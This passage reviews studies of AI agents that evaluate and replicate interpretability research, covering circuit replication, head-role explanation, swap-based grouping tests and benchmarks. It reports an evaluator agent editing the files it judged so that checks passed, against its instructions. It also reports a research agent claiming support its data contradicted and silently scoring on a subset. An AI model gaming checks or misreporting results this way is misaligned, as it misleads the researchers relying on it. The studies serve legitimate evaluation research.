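Separate agents then fill in yes-or-no checklists on three topics. For coherence, they check whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code follows the plan, and whether the effects are large enough to matter. For reproducibility, they run the code, then repeat the experiment in a fresh session without seeing the report. Another agent compares the two sets of results, which must agree to within 5%. For generalisability, the checking agents have up to three tries to find at least one new model and one new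 input on which the finding holds.

The test set had 30 projects. An AI research agent had tried to replicate published work in ten of them, including the IOI circuit, induction heads and the modular addition network. It had explored open questions in another ten, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The last ten were repositories that human researchers had released with their papers. Three of the study's authors filled in the same checklists by hand, one person per project.

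MechEvalAgent agreed with the human reviewers on 86.4% of the checks for replications and 80.5% for each of the other two groups. It caught 67 of the 87 failures the humans found and reported 51 others. Agreement fell to about 45% when the evaluator could not run the code.

One of the 51 explains why the repeat of the acronym project gave a higher correlation than the original. The research agent had scored its circuit on only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the human reviewer noticed nothing wrong. In another case, the code meant to validate the results checked only whether an item was on a list, not whether it was valid for the task.

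The figure of 51 probably overstates the agent's performance. MechEvalAgent evaluated each project three times, and a check counted as failed if it failed in any run, while the human reviewer reviewed it only once. Some disagreements were also about definitions. The agent and the human reviewers agreed only 30–40% of the time on whether code was redundant, because the agent flagged copied blocks that the humans accepted. Still, the human reviewers rated the agent's assessments over 4.7 out of 5 on average.

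The most worrying failure was the research agent's attempt at IOI. The agent reported strong support for its hypothesis, although its circuit scored −4.2% of the full model's performance, which presumably means it tended to favour the wrong name. *The Story is Not the Science* suggests that the agent may have remembered the published conclusion. By Nosek and Errington's standard, a replicator that reports success regardless of the data provides no evidence.

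The evaluator had a similar bias. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was judging to make a check pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter file permissions and prompts mostly stopped this. The same model also produces the repeat experiments in a new session, so it can make the same mistakes again.

### Working out what each head does

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) set an agent a harder task. They gave it the list of parts in a published circuit and asked it to work out what each part does. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, had 20 example prompts and could use activation patching, attention patterns and the logit lens, which shows the tokens that a part's output makes more likely. In each round, it proposed several explanations and designed experiments to choose between them. It averaged 14.2 tool calls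 per part. Claude then grouped the parts by function.

The six tasks were IOI in GPT-2 small and in Pythia 160M, greater-than and acronyms in GPT-2 small, Colored Objects in GPT-2 medium, and remembering which object is in which box in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-5 judged which published description best matched each of the agent's explanations.

The agent came fairly close to the human experts, but so did a much simpler system in which Claude saw one fixed set of results and could not run further experiments. Haklay and colleagues therefore examined the test itself and found three problems.

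The published account may be wrong or incomplete. Tigges and colleagues labelled head 2.6 in Pythia 160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. That is far more often than chance, so the label has some basis, but an agent that rejected it would lose marks for a defensible answer.

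Comparing final answers also ignores how the agent reached them. While studying one IOI head, the agent wrote new prompts to test whether the head responds to companies as well as people. The simpler system couldn't do anything like this, but the test didn't count toward the agent's score.

The third problem is that the models can recall published results. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run anything, it correctly listed the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads and most of the others by layer and number. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered parts of the circuit. During the experiments, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and its explanations mostly used different terms from the paper's, so a reader of the transcripts could easily have missed the problem. For the box task, Claude said it didn't know the published circuit but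 still guessed an algorithm much like the published one.

To see how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results for IOI. They mixed each result with a randomly shuffled copy:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}.$$

If Claude were only reciting the paper from memory, the noise shouldn't affect its accuracy. Accuracy barely changed up to $\alpha = 0.7$, then fell substantially, so Claude did use the evidence. The stable accuracy up to that point is harder to interpret, because Claude could have recovered the pattern without remembering the paper. Suppose a head's output gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9. At $\alpha = 0.7$, Claude would see about 0.27 for "Mary" and 0.63 for some random token. Over ten prompts, the random tokens would have nothing in common, while the right name would keep showing up.

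### Swapping heads instead of comparing descriptions

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They swap the weights that decide where each head attends (KQ), then separately those that decide what it copies (OV). The distance between two heads is

$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right),$$

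where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much a swap changes the next-token probabilities. They then calculate how well a grouping of heads fits these distances. If $a$ is a head's average distance to the rest of its group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group, its silhouette score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$, for example, the score is 0.6. A negative score suggests that the head belongs elsewhere.

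| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | Simpler system, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia 160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Colored Objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

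The agent's groups were better than random ones but, on average, worse than the experts'. Its best run beat the experts on three tasks. Groupings that scored well also tended to match the published ones, with a rank correlation of 0.74 for IOI in GPT-2 small. In Pythia, the correlation was only 0.03. The Pythia circuit is the one with the disputed head, so the low correlation may be partly due to the published grouping.

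The swap test measures only how heads are grouped, not how the groups are labeled. An agent could call the name movers "punctuation heads" and get the same score. The test may also be too strict, since heads in different layers read different versions of the residual stream, and a head might fail in another's place even if both normally do the same job. The experts' score of 0.02 on Colored Objects could mean that their groups are poor or that the test doesn't detect what the heads have in common. Haklay and colleagues present the test only as a proof of concept.

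### Tests with answers that aren't in the literature

A simpler way to limit agents' recall of published findings is to use circuits that nobody has written about. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, and left out IOI because agents might remember it. Their agent, which they ran with four language models, observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal by intervening.

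| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts given the right type of role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions (0–1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Circuits whose task it identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because there were only five types of role and always choosing the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. The stronger models usually started with a sensible hypothesis. Most failures came later, from incomplete tests, broken code or hypotheses that the agent never resolved. On a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B, Claude explained eight of ten parts correctly, but it may again have recalled the published result.

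In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 16 recent interpretability papers. Each agent received only the claim, without the paper or its code, and had to design the experiment. Human experts scored the agents' use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis of results. The Mechanist system, which has a library of 32 interpretability methods, scored 83–92% on these four measures, about 9–13 points above Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. The scores don't measure how many of the claims replicated.

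In one case, Claude Code used a different steering method from the one the experiment called for, and the evaluation counted this against it. That is fair if the aim is to reimplement the experiment. But an agent given only the claim is closer to re-testing it, and a re-test can legitimately use a different method.

Agents can also search existing dictionaries. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text, and asked them to find the best feature for each among the 131,072 in a Gemma Scope dictionary. Among the agents, Kimi K3 did best at finding features that distinguish the concept from similar texts, scoring 92.9, compared with 98.9 for features chosen by experts. When the researchers used the features to steer the model's output, Grok 4.6 did best among the agents but scored only 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts. Part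 of that gap may be due to a different method of choosing the steering strength for the experts' features. But Tan and colleagues found that agents also often misread their own measurements, which better search alone wouldn't fix.

### Which replications are now cheap?

Agents are already good at rerunning code that works. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models have effectively saturated CORE-Bench, which asks agents to rerun papers already known to be reproducible. Its own benchmark is harder. Agents must recover one chosen result from each of 100 machine learning papers from NeurIPS 2025, using whatever each paper's authors released.

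| What the authors released | What the agent must do | Best success rate | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Run or evaluate the model | 41% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Code and data | Train the model first | 27% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| No code | Write the method from the paper | 15% | Muse Spark 1.2 |

The other two agents used Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7. Stronger models would probably do better, and many interpretability experiments are simpler than these. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so most agents gave up or wrongly thought they had finished. The most common mistake was to implement the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. Replicators could make this mistake less common by having the agent reproduce a small intermediate result before it continues.

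AI agents already save labour in interpretability. In the MechEvalAgent study, human reviewers needed about an hour to evaluate each replication and 3.35 hours for each human-written repository. The agent usually took under 30 minutes for projects by AI agents and around an hour for the human-written ones. Agents are also making small experiments quick to reimplement, though someone still has to check the code and the conclusion.

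However, making replication attempts easier can create a new backlog of results to check. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, describes a 19-day event in 2026 in which 1,221 people used coding agents to check papers from across machine learning. They examined 2,226 papers and fully reproduced 266, or 12%. Different teams got conflicting results for 242 papers. Salunkhe and colleagues note that the organisers re-verified every claimed falsification, work that grows with the number of attempts.

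Someone still has to decide what counts as success when agents carry out the replications. MechEvalAgent passes a finding on generalisability if it holds for one example in one new model. Sometimes it checked only whether early layers in the new model played a similar role, which the human reviewers considered too little evidence that the finding transfers. As with Trott's kinds of correspondence, whether the same evidence passes could depend on the rule used.

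The disputed IOI scores raise a similar problem, but agents could help with this one. Even with attention heads as the unit, the ablation options that Miller and colleagues list allow up to 96 combinations. An agent could run all the sensible ones and report the full range of scores instead of relying on one choice. Researchers would still have to decide which ablations test the claim they care about.

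Before trusting agents with this work, researchers should measure how often agents confirm false claims. They could give an agent a mix of correct circuit descriptions and altered ones in which some heads' roles are swapped. The models should be trained from new seeds so that the agent can't rely on head numbers it remembers. An agent that endorsed the altered circuits as readily as the real ones would be useless as a replicator, even if it closely matched the experts on IOI.
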